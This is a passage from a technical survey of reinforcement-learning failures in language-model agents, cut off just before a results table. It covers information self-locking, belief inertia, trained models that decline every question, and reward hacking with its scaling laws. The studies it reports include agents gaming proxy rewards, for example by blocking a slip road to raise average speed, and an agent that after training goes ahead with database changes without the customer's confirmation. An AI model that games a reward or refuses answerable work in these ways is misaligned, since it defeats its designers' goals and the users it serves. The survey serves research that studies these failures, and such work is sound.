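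Ge et al. and Wang can both be right because they study different rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies advantages by at most 3, compared with 2 for an evenly split group. Adding a small extra reward removes that limit. In the pool with eight nonzero rewards, the standard deviation was 0.02, so the division multiplied advantages by 50.

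An extra reward also creates a training signal in groups that would otherwise contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on their mathematics problems would be entirely right or entirely wrong. If an extra reward varied within those groups, each would produce full-sized advantages.

An adaptive step size helps when the whole reward represents the goal. But a designer may multiply a prediction reward by 0.1 so that it counts less than success, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo that weighting. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch preserves the relative sizes of rewards in different groups, which may be why REINFORCE++ did not collapse under the prediction reward. Batch-wide division may perform somewhat worse when only correct answers are rewarded, since it did worse than within-group division in Ge and colleagues'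 experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models.

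## Agents that stop gathering and using evidence while reward rises

An agent can fail to learn part of its task even when the reward measures exactly what its designers want. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained agents that had to ask for the information they needed, and rewarded them only for the final answer. The reward often rose during training, but the agents' questions did not improve, and the agents became only slightly better at using the replies. Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking.

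### Two skills that earn credit together

One of the tasks comes from *MediQ* (2024), a benchmark that turns medical exam questions into conversations. The agent starts with the patient's age, gender and main complaint, and must choose among four possible answers to a medical question. It can ask the patient questions. A second language model plays the patient and sometimes replies that it cannot answer. After each reply, the agent writes a score between 0 and 1 for each of the four possible answers.

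Success takes two skills. Action selection decides what to ask, and therefore what the agent gets to observe. Belief tracking turns each reply into an updated opinion. If $b_t$ is the agent's belief at turn $t$, $a_t$ its question, $o_t$ the reply and $s^*$ the true diagnosis, the probability of a rollout is

$$p(b_0)\prod_t \pi^{\text{as}}(a_t\mid b_t)\;O(o_t\mid s^*,a_t)\;\pi^{\text{bt}}(b_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t,o_t).$$

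The middle factor belongs to the patient, so the policy gradient splits into one sum over questions and another over belief updates.

Each sum is small when the other skill is weak. Suppose that one question would settle the diagnosis. The agent asks it with probability $a$ and then uses the reply correctly with probability $u$. Otherwise it guesses among the four candidates. Its success rate is

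$$\tfrac14+\tfrac34\,a\,u.$$

Asking the question raises the success rate by $\tfrac34u$, which is 67.5 percentage points for an agent that uses 90% of the replies but only 7.5 for one that uses 10%. Similarly, using the reply raises the success rate by $\tfrac34a$ on average, which is little if the agent seldom asks. Even a perfect critic would give the decisive question little credit if the agent then ignored the reply, so this problem is different from the dilution of credit over many turns.

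Zou and colleagues tested half of this by keeping the questions and replies fixed and changing only how the beliefs were updated. Rollouts with more informative questions earned clearly more reward when hand-written rules or a stronger language model updated the beliefs, but informativeness and reward were only weakly correlated when the agent updated its own beliefs.

### A bound on how fast the agent can improve

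The theorem in the paper uses two quantities. Informativeness, $I$, is how much belief in the truth would rise on average if an ideal Bayesian reasoner followed the agent's rule for choosing questions. Belief-tracking capability, $C$, is the average total of all upward steps in the agent's own belief in the truth. The agent is locked when both are below small thresholds, $I\le\delta$ and $C\le\varepsilon$. In that region, one update with step size $\eta$ can raise them by at most

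$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta I\\ \Delta C\end{pmatrix}\le\eta\begin{pmatrix}0&\alpha\\ \beta_I&\beta_C\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}I\\ C\end{pmatrix}+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. So the agent's questions can improve only in proportion to how well it already uses replies, and its use of replies can improve only in proportion to the current levels of the two skills. The proof assumes that:

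- the expected reward rises smoothly with the agent's final belief in the truth;
- the harm from bad belief updates does not depend on which question the agent asked;
- after any question, the expected gain in belief is at most a fixed multiple of $C$;
- from any belief the agent can reach, the information still available is at most a fixed multiple of $I$;
- a small difference in belief now leads to at most a proportionate difference later;
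- gradients are bounded and a first-order approximation holds.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption about gains in belief. $C$ is an average over the agent's own rollouts, so it is low for an agent that seldom asks anything useful, even if that agent would understand a useful reply perfectly. Suppose the agent asks the decisive question once in a hundred rollouts, its belief in the truth then rises by 0.75, and it gains nothing otherwise. Then $C$ is 0.0075 and the "fixed multiple" must be at least 100. The constant $\alpha$ grows with that multiple, so the bound barely constrains this agent.

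The proof also leaves two issues unresolved. First, it bounds only the effect of each skill's update on that same skill, although both skills share the same parameters. The same argument would cover the cross-effects, but with a positive number in place of the 0. Second, the bound on $\Delta C$ omits the agent's starting belief in the truth, treating it as a baseline that can be ignored. The inequality used in the proof does not cancel that baseline, which is not small with four candidates.

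Taken as stated, the theorem implies a minimum time in the locked region. If belief tracking starts no higher than informativeness, and $\delta$ is at least $\varepsilon$, an agent with initial informativeness $I_0$ stays locked for at least about

$$K\approx\frac{1}{\eta m}\,\log\frac{\varepsilon}{I_0},\qquad m=\max(\alpha,\;\beta_I+\beta_C)$$

updates, leaving out small corrections. If $\eta m$ were 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, an agent starting at 0.01 would stay locked for at least 230 updates, and one starting at 0.001 for at least 460. Because the dependence is logarithmic, a start ten times worse adds a fixed delay. Zou and colleagues do not estimate the constants, so the theorem gives no figure for a real run. They write that a locked agent is unlikely to recover without intervention, but the theorem proves only a delay.

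### Replacing every reply with "Unknown"

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention on MediQ. Zou and colleagues replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown" and measured how much the agent's success fell:

| Agent | Normal replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

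Training halved the damage from losing the patient's replies. Belief consistency, a measure of how far the agent stuck to its initial judgement, rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Zou and colleagues conclude that the agent had become stubborn and that the replies had less influence on its decisions.

Training raised success by 19.75 points with normal replies and by 25 points with no information from the patient, so the gain did not come from better use of the conversation.

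That would also happen if the trained agent needed the replies less. Training may have taught it to get more out of the opening description. It now succeeds 55.5% of the time without replies, which leaves fewer failures for them to fix. Before training, the replies removed a net 15% of the failures that occurred without them (10.75 of 69.5 percentage points). After training, they removed 12% (5.5 of 44.5), so by this measure the agent's use of evidence barely changed.

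The rise in consistency is also ambiguous. An agent that receives only "Unknown" as a reply has no reason to change its mind, and the labels that Zou and colleagues later use in training encourage it not to. Their description doesn't make clear whether they measured consistency with the replies replaced. If they did, a higher value could mean better judgement.

All four success rates are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests 400 test cases. If so, the 5.25-point difference between the two drops is only about one standard error, treating the four scores as independent. Using the same cases throughout would make the comparison more precise. The paper's main results also give different scores for the same task (39.00% before training and 50.50% after ordinary PPO) without explaining the discrepancy.

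Contradictory evidence would distinguish an agent that needs less evidence from one that ignores it better than missing evidence would. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested tool-using agents both ways. Hiding a decisive record cut the probability that an agent acted by 37 to 45 percentage points. In a smaller set of cases, changing a record so that it ruled out the action cut that probability by 55 to 70 points. A similar test in MediQ could use a patient's reply that rules out the diagnosis suggested by the opening description. An agent that merely needs less evidence should still change its answer, while one that ignores evidence would not.

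*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with users who always replied in full. The reward for the retail tasks checks only the final state of the shop's database, not whether the customer agreed to the change. When the experimenters hid the customer's "yes", an untrained four-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead with the change 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. Training can't have reduced the agent's need to ask, because knowledge about shops can't tell it whether a particular customer has agreed.

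### Too little searching and too much

Outcome rewards do not always make agents gather less evidence. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that search agents trained on outcomes alone sometimes answered without searching, repeated queries or issued invalid ones. Rollouts with these faults were correct less often. But *AdaSearch* (2025) found that Search-R1, another search agent trained on outcomes, searched for every question, including those it could have answered from memory. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning kept exploring when a tool's result redirected them to another tool or value, whereas agents trained on examples nearly stopped.

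Agents can search more without using evidence better. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents with seven or eight billion parameters could recognise useless search results but rarely stopped searching because of them, and that outcome training had not taught Search-R1 to stop either. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that training a model with an image-cropping tool reduced the harm from unhelpful tool calls more reliably than it taught the model to correct its failures by using the tool. Self-locking is therefore one possible result of outcome training, and the theorem covers only agents that start with both skills weak.

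### Crediting the useful steps

The remedy that Zou and colleagues propose, AReW, adds a rough label to each step. A question gets +1 if it brings out new information and −1 if it is repeated or the patient cannot answer it. A belief update gets +1 if it moves the right way, for instance by raising the agent's confidence in the correct answer, and −1 if it does not. If a rollout has $P$ positive and $N$ negative labels, its advantages change to

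$$A_t\leftarrow A_t+w\,u_t,\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}+1/P&\text{if the label is }+1\\-1/N&\text{if the label is }-1\end{cases}$$

where $w$ sets the strength. Take a failed rollout with an advantage of −1 on every step, two useful questions and three useless ones. With $w=0.6$, the useful questions get −0.7 and the useless ones −1.2. The additions sum to zero, so they shift credit between steps without rewarding the rollout as a whole.

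They also require at least one label of each kind. When every question in a rollout is useless, the question labels have no effect, so they would not help an agent that never asked a useful question.

Zou and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with two versions of the method on seven tasks and two models. They report notable improvements in 27 of the 28 comparisons and a gain of 0.4 points in the other. In the preference tasks, the agent must infer a user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user prefers on certain attributes. In FloDial, it diagnoses faults in devices.

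| Task and model | PPO | With question labels | With question and belief labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes per question, Qwen 7B | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| MediQ, Qwen 7B | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| FloDial-Hard, Qwen 7B | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Preferences, all eight attributes, Llama 8B | 55.2 | 55.6 | 61.3 |

On MediQ, question labels that need no answer key raised success by nearly seven points. This is evidence against the rival reading, because it shows that the agent trained with ordinary PPO had not already got everything it could from the conversation. Question labels alone also improved belief tracking somewhat, as the theory predicts. The belief labels are weaker evidence for the theory because many of them use the correct answer, which gives the agent extra supervision at every turn.

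To test robustness, Zou and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random:

| Share of labels flipped | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| FloDial-Hard | 36.0 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 23.3 | 21.3 |

The theory predicts that the extra improvement in informativeness is proportional to $2\,\mathrm{Acc}-1$, where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the weighted share of correct labels. With half the labels flipped, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is one half and the expected benefit is zero, but the preference agent still beat PPO by 12 points. It also did much better with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%. The most likely explanation is that results vary by tens of points between runs, in which case some of the smaller gains may also be luck.

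Using the same labels as extra rewards worked less well than reweighting. With 20% of the labels flipped, the preference agent scored 32.3 with extra rewards and 65.0 with reweighting. However, reweighting with too large a $w$ made training unstable and eventually caused collapse.

The most practical test used the telecom tasks from τ²-bench, where both the support agent and the simulated customer can make repairs. Under PPO, a 14-billion-parameter agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but tasks that needed the agent to make a repair remained hard. With reweighting, the agent kept using its tools, and the average reward over the same 70 training steps was 0.50, compared with 0.20 without it. In a related test without a customer, the positive labels included matches with the benchmark's list of expected actions, which provides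 far more information than a final score.

Zou and colleagues also report self-locking under GRPO and suggest that sampling more rollouts may not solve it. But they used only three rollouts per group, so their experiment cannot show what happens with groups of 32.

Other methods also supply the missing credit. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), earlier work by some of the same researchers, ends a rollout early once the agent's beliefs are stuck. In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address the same dependence between separate agents, where a useful search report can go unrewarded because another agent fails to use it. They train the searchers to match a teacher's token probabilities and train the other agents on the outcome reward. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 38.7%, compared with 34.6% when a language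 model judged the reports.

### Beliefs that survive a contradicting observation

In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, an agent may see a knife on a countertop and then write that it still needs to find a knife. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying failure belief inertia. Measuring mutual information could easily fail to detect it, because an agent can describe the room in detail in its reasoning and still overlook the knife.

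Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored a new observation. To see what the agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history and compared the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". They subtracted the same comparison made without any history, which removes the model's general leaning on that question. They did this at three points:

1. Before the action, the agent had no strong belief either way.
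2. After the action but before its result, the agent had a strong and wrong belief.
3. After the observation that contradicted it, the belief had weakened slightly but was still wrong.

When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the environment to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and success rose markedly. This suggests the agents could act well once they had the right belief. But the description covered the true state of the environment, so it may have helped with more than the observation they had overlooked.

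Their remedy asks the agent to write down what it expected, compare that with what it observed, and update a written summary of the situation. For a three-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, this raised the success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 70.8% to 79.1%, and on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, from 52.8% to 70.8%. Extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain, since with an untrained model on ALFWorld, the method reached 49.8%, while repeated reflection reached 46.3% with slightly more reasoning tokens.

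Belief inertia resembles the belief-tracking half of self-locking. Wang and colleagues found it in agents trained by reinforcement learning and in agents trained only on examples, so it is not evidence that reinforcement learning causes the problem. They also selected cases where the agent had ignored something, so their probe cannot measure how often agents do so.

### A policy that learns not to answer

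A policy can cut off its own evidence more completely by declining to act. Some researchers try to reduce made-up answers by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model is right with probability $q$, answering earns $m=q-\lambda(1-q)$ on average. The model should therefore answer whenever $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 82% for $\lambda=4.5$. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on this reward can instead produce a model that declines every question.

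Let $p$ be the probability of answering and $v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the quantity that training adjusts, with $v_0$ its value in the reference model. The expected reward is $pm$. A small change in $v$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, and the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to $p$ is $v-v_0$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dv}\,(pm)=p(1-p)\,m,\qquad \frac{d}{dv}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}=p(1-p)\,(v-v_0).$$

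Both gradients contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which goes to zero as the model stops answering. The distance $v-v_0$ grows, but only logarithmically. Suppose the reference model answers 88% of the time. When $p$ falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the distance nearly doubles, but the pull towards the reference model becomes more than 500 times weaker. The pull from an entropy bonus weakens in the same way.

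This leaves few groups with mixed rewards, as very hard tasks do. A model that answers once in a thousand attempts gives no answer in more than 99% of groups of eight.

Declining to answer is right for questions the model usually gets wrong. The damage comes from shared parameters, because a push to abstain on hard questions also lowers the probability of answering easy ones. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions:

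- answering every question would lose points on average;
- all questions share a limited internal signal that decides whether to answer;
- abstaining is an action that the policy can choose.

If each question had its own adjustable $v$, the model would settle close to the correct rule.

The average reward rises throughout, as it might if the model were gradually learning to avoid mistakes. If $p$ is small and answering loses $|m|$ on average, $v$ falls at the rate $p|m|$, so $p$ falls at about $p^2|m|$. After training time $t$, this gives $p\approx1/(|m|t)$. The average reward, $-p|m|$, therefore climbs towards zero like $-1/t$.

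Che and colleagues tested this on factual questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tracked 500 held-out questions from a group the model usually answered correctly. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal only from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. At the end, the collapsed model's task gradient was zero and its KL penalty gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$, while the control's task gradient had a norm of 108.

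One seven-billion-parameter model recovered from collapse. It had stopped answering by step 10 and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. This happened in a single run, and the researchers had built the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points.

GRPO also distorts the penalty for wrong answers. When only one rollout in a group answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer counts exactly as much as a right one, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The confidence threshold for answering then moves to 50%.

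Reversing the KL divergence, so that it measures how badly the policy covers the reference model's outputs, would keep some pressure on the model to answer. Its gradient is $p-p_0$, where $p_0$ is the reference model's probability of answering, and this does not vanish as $p$ goes to zero. The repair that Che and colleagues recommend is to remove abstention from training altogether. The model always answers and also reports a confidence $c$. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

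$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2,\qquad \alpha>1.$$

The operator withholds low-confidence answers only after training. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $c$ is $2(q-c)$, where $q$ is the probability that the answer is correct, so it is zero only when the stated confidence is accurate. Without the bonus for correctness, a model that was always wrong and reported zero confidence would score 1, higher than the 0.76 average for a model that was right 40% of the time and reported 40% confidence.

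With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The confidence in these experiments came from a simple trained readout of the model's internal state, so whether a model could report its confidence in words remains untested. The fix also depends on being able to demand an answer during training without side effects, which is easy for trivia but harder for an agent whose actions have consequences.

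Penalties for wrong answers do not always make a model stop answering. *TIAR* (2026) uses a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, and Che and colleagues accept that it reduced made-up answers without runaway refusal. In one example from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the same penalty cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8% in a model trained on logic puzzles. But abstentions rose from zero to 70.3%, so correct answers must have fallen from about 52% to 22%.

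*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) helps explain why the results differ. The outcome depends on whether the model becomes accurate enough before it stops answering. The model started at 70.1% accuracy, so answering would lose points on average once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 2.34. With a penalty 1.25 times that threshold, the model still answered 94% of the time, because its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps. With a penalty four times the threshold, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77–80%, and it stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

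*Abstain-R1* (2026) prevents excessive refusal more directly by penalising "I don't know" on questions that have an answer. This restored accuracy and reduced false refusals, but it works only if the trainer knows in advance which questions have answers.

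## Reward hacking and over-optimisation: definitions and results

Reward hacking starts from a reward that measures something other than the designers' goal, or only part of it. A reward for correct diagnoses does measure what its designers want, even if an agent can collect it without learning to ask good questions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with a familiar example of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. The boat may well be responding to what is on the screen, whereas in template collapse the agent's reasoning loses its connection with the particular task.

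Cases like this are easy to recognise, but reward hacking is hard to define. Some of the best-known results count as reward hacking under one of the two definitions below but not the other. Both definitions compare $J(\pi)$, the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, with $\tilde J(\pi)$, its average proxy reward.

### Proxies that rank two policies the wrong way round

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

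$$\tilde J(\pi')>\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi).$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if, within the set of policies under consideration, no switch from a policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does.

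The second proxy fails once the robot can randomise between actions. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9 each day and otherwise rests. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 in true reward. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

The same thing happens with almost any proxy. A policy's average reward is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy earns it. It is therefore linear in those frequencies. Write the two reward functions as vectors and scale them to length 1, with $u$ for the proxy and $v$ for the true reward. Now shift the frequencies slightly in the direction $u-v$. The two average rewards change in proportion to

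$$u\cdot(u-v)=1-u\cdot v,\qquad v\cdot(u-v)=-(1-u\cdot v).$$

Unless $u$ and $v$ are identical, the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. (The frequencies cannot all vary independently, so the argument applies to the part of each reward that the choice of policy can affect.)

Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. The result also holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because these sets still leave room for a small policy change in any direction. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite. Language models are stochastic policies because they sample their outputs, but the theorem does not strictly cover them because a network of fixed size cannot represent every stochastic policy.

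If the goal is to solve puzzles, the Sokoban reward used for agent training is hackable in this sense, because an agent that never solves a puzzle can score higher than one that sometimes does. An agent that solves one puzzle in a hundred, scoring 10.6 on it, and fails the rest after ten moves averages about −0.88, while an agent that fails every puzzle after five moves averages −0.5.

Nearly every proxy is hackable, so calling a proxy "hackable" does not distinguish the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. The definition also compares only the average returns of two policies, so it does not test whether either policy responds to its input.

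### Doing worse than a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose proxies. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. Their definition therefore has two parts:

1. The proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions that a reference policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ visits.
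2. A policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, so $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{base}})$.

The first condition rules out absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold for how bad the result must be.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of a highway. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the definition works:

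| Traffic | Share of time under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congested | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Flowing freely | 49.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Slip road blocked | 0.1% | 3 | −10 |

The correlation is 0.75 and the reference policy averages 1.49 in true reward. A policy that always blocks the slip road scores 3 on the proxy and −10 in true reward, so it meets both conditions. The proxy looked good because the reference policy almost never visited the case where the proxy was badly wrong.

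In the simulation, cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip road, which let the highway traffic run freely while the cars behind them waited. Standing still requires almost no information about the surrounding traffic, so this hacking policy may respond very little to its input, though Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure this.

The two definitions disagree about many ordinary training runs. Suppose the true reward is 1 before training, 3 halfway through and 2 at the end, while the proxy reward rises throughout. The second half of training is over-optimisation, and the halfway and final policies are a pair that makes the proxy hackable. But the final policy still has a higher true reward than the initial policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking if the initial policy is the reference.

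They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy,

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies visit each situation and action. For the policy that always blocks the slip road, $\chi^2$ is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, while the KL divergence is log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. If the reference policy blocked the road a thousand times less often, the KL divergence would double, but $\chi^2$ would grow a thousandfold. A $\chi^2$ penalty therefore penalises behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows much more heavily than a KL penalty does.

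The table shows the median true reward over five seeds in each of five environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | With KL penalty on actions | With $\chi^2$ penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
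| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every setting, training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking, while training with the $\chi^2$ penalty outperformed the reference policy. However, the penalty results are for the best penalty strength, and finding it requires access to the true reward, which a designer usually lacks.

The usual KL penalty has a weakness in long episodes, where small changes to each action can add up to a very different course of events. If an agent's tokens diverge from the reference model by only 0.01 nats each, a rollout of 1,000 tokens diverges by 10 nats. With that much divergence, the agent could routinely produce a kind of episode that the reference model would produce once in 22,000 attempts.

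### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

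Gao and colleagues then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and an initial gold reward of 0, the results fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

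The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at $e\approx2.7$ times its peak distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the formulas hold that far, there is a wide range of distances over which a policy is over-optimised but still better than the initial model. The policy is reward hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues only beyond the distance where the curve returns to zero.

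Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, because noise in the proxy is not enough to explain it. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. If the proxy were simply the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, selecting answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy would gain 1 point of gold reward on average, and selecting for higher proxy scores would gain more.

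Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

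Gao and colleagues did not measure whether over-optimised policies still responded to the prompt. Best-of-$n$ sampling cannot easily turn an unrelated answer into a template reused across prompts, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as probable as before, a limit that reinforcement learning does not have. They mention other experiments in which optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better, which suggests that the policies had become somewhat less sensitive to the question.

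Later work extends these curves to other methods and to the amount of data. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

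Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain why true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy diverges by at most $K$ nats, its average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta\le\frac Kt+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

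Setting $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest bound, $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limits the gain. If there are $M$ comparisons and a fraction $p$ of their answers is relevant to any given prompt, the gain cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ and its square root fit almost equally well, explaining 99.0% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. The square root had a clearer advantage with larger proxies. The theory gives an upper bound on true reward but does not explain why true reward falls after its peak. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so they do not cover agents that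 learn over many turns.

### Capability thresholds

Over-optimisation can also appear suddenly as agents become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose and the video game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability mainly through network size, and in some settings through training time, action precision or observation quality. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped sharply at a capability threshold, where the agent's behaviour visibly changed.

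On a highway with a slip road, small networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks parked the car on the slip road, which raised average speed but made journeys longer. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both infections and restrictions low on average but had a political downside that the proxy omitted. A policy that parks the car hardly needs to respond to its input, whereas a pandemic policy that adjusts restrictions as test results arrive still depends on its input.

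In most of the environments that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and true rewards remained strongly correlated even for agents that had learned to hack, so positive correlation did little to prevent hacking. The exception was average speed on the merging highway, which correlated negatively with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for average speed under a policy modelled on human drivers, so whether a proxy meets their first condition can depend on the reference policy.

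The choice of "true" reward can also be debatable, so the same treatment could count as hacking in one study and success in another. In their glucose simulation, Pan and colleagues used the cost of treatment as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. Laidlaw and colleagues used health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin.

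The networks in these experiments were small by current standards and learned each task from scratch. Language-model agents start with much more knowledge, which changes how they find an exploit.

### Language-model agents in the safety gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts nine small grid environments from 2017 so that a language model can play them as text. An agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. In five environments, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants. In the other four, the two rewards are the same, and the difficulty comes from hazards, changed layouts or other agents.

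They first tested four existing models without further training. The table shows results for two of them in the five environments that have a hidden reward, listing observed reward followed by hidden reward. Qwen3-Thinking has 235 billion parameters.

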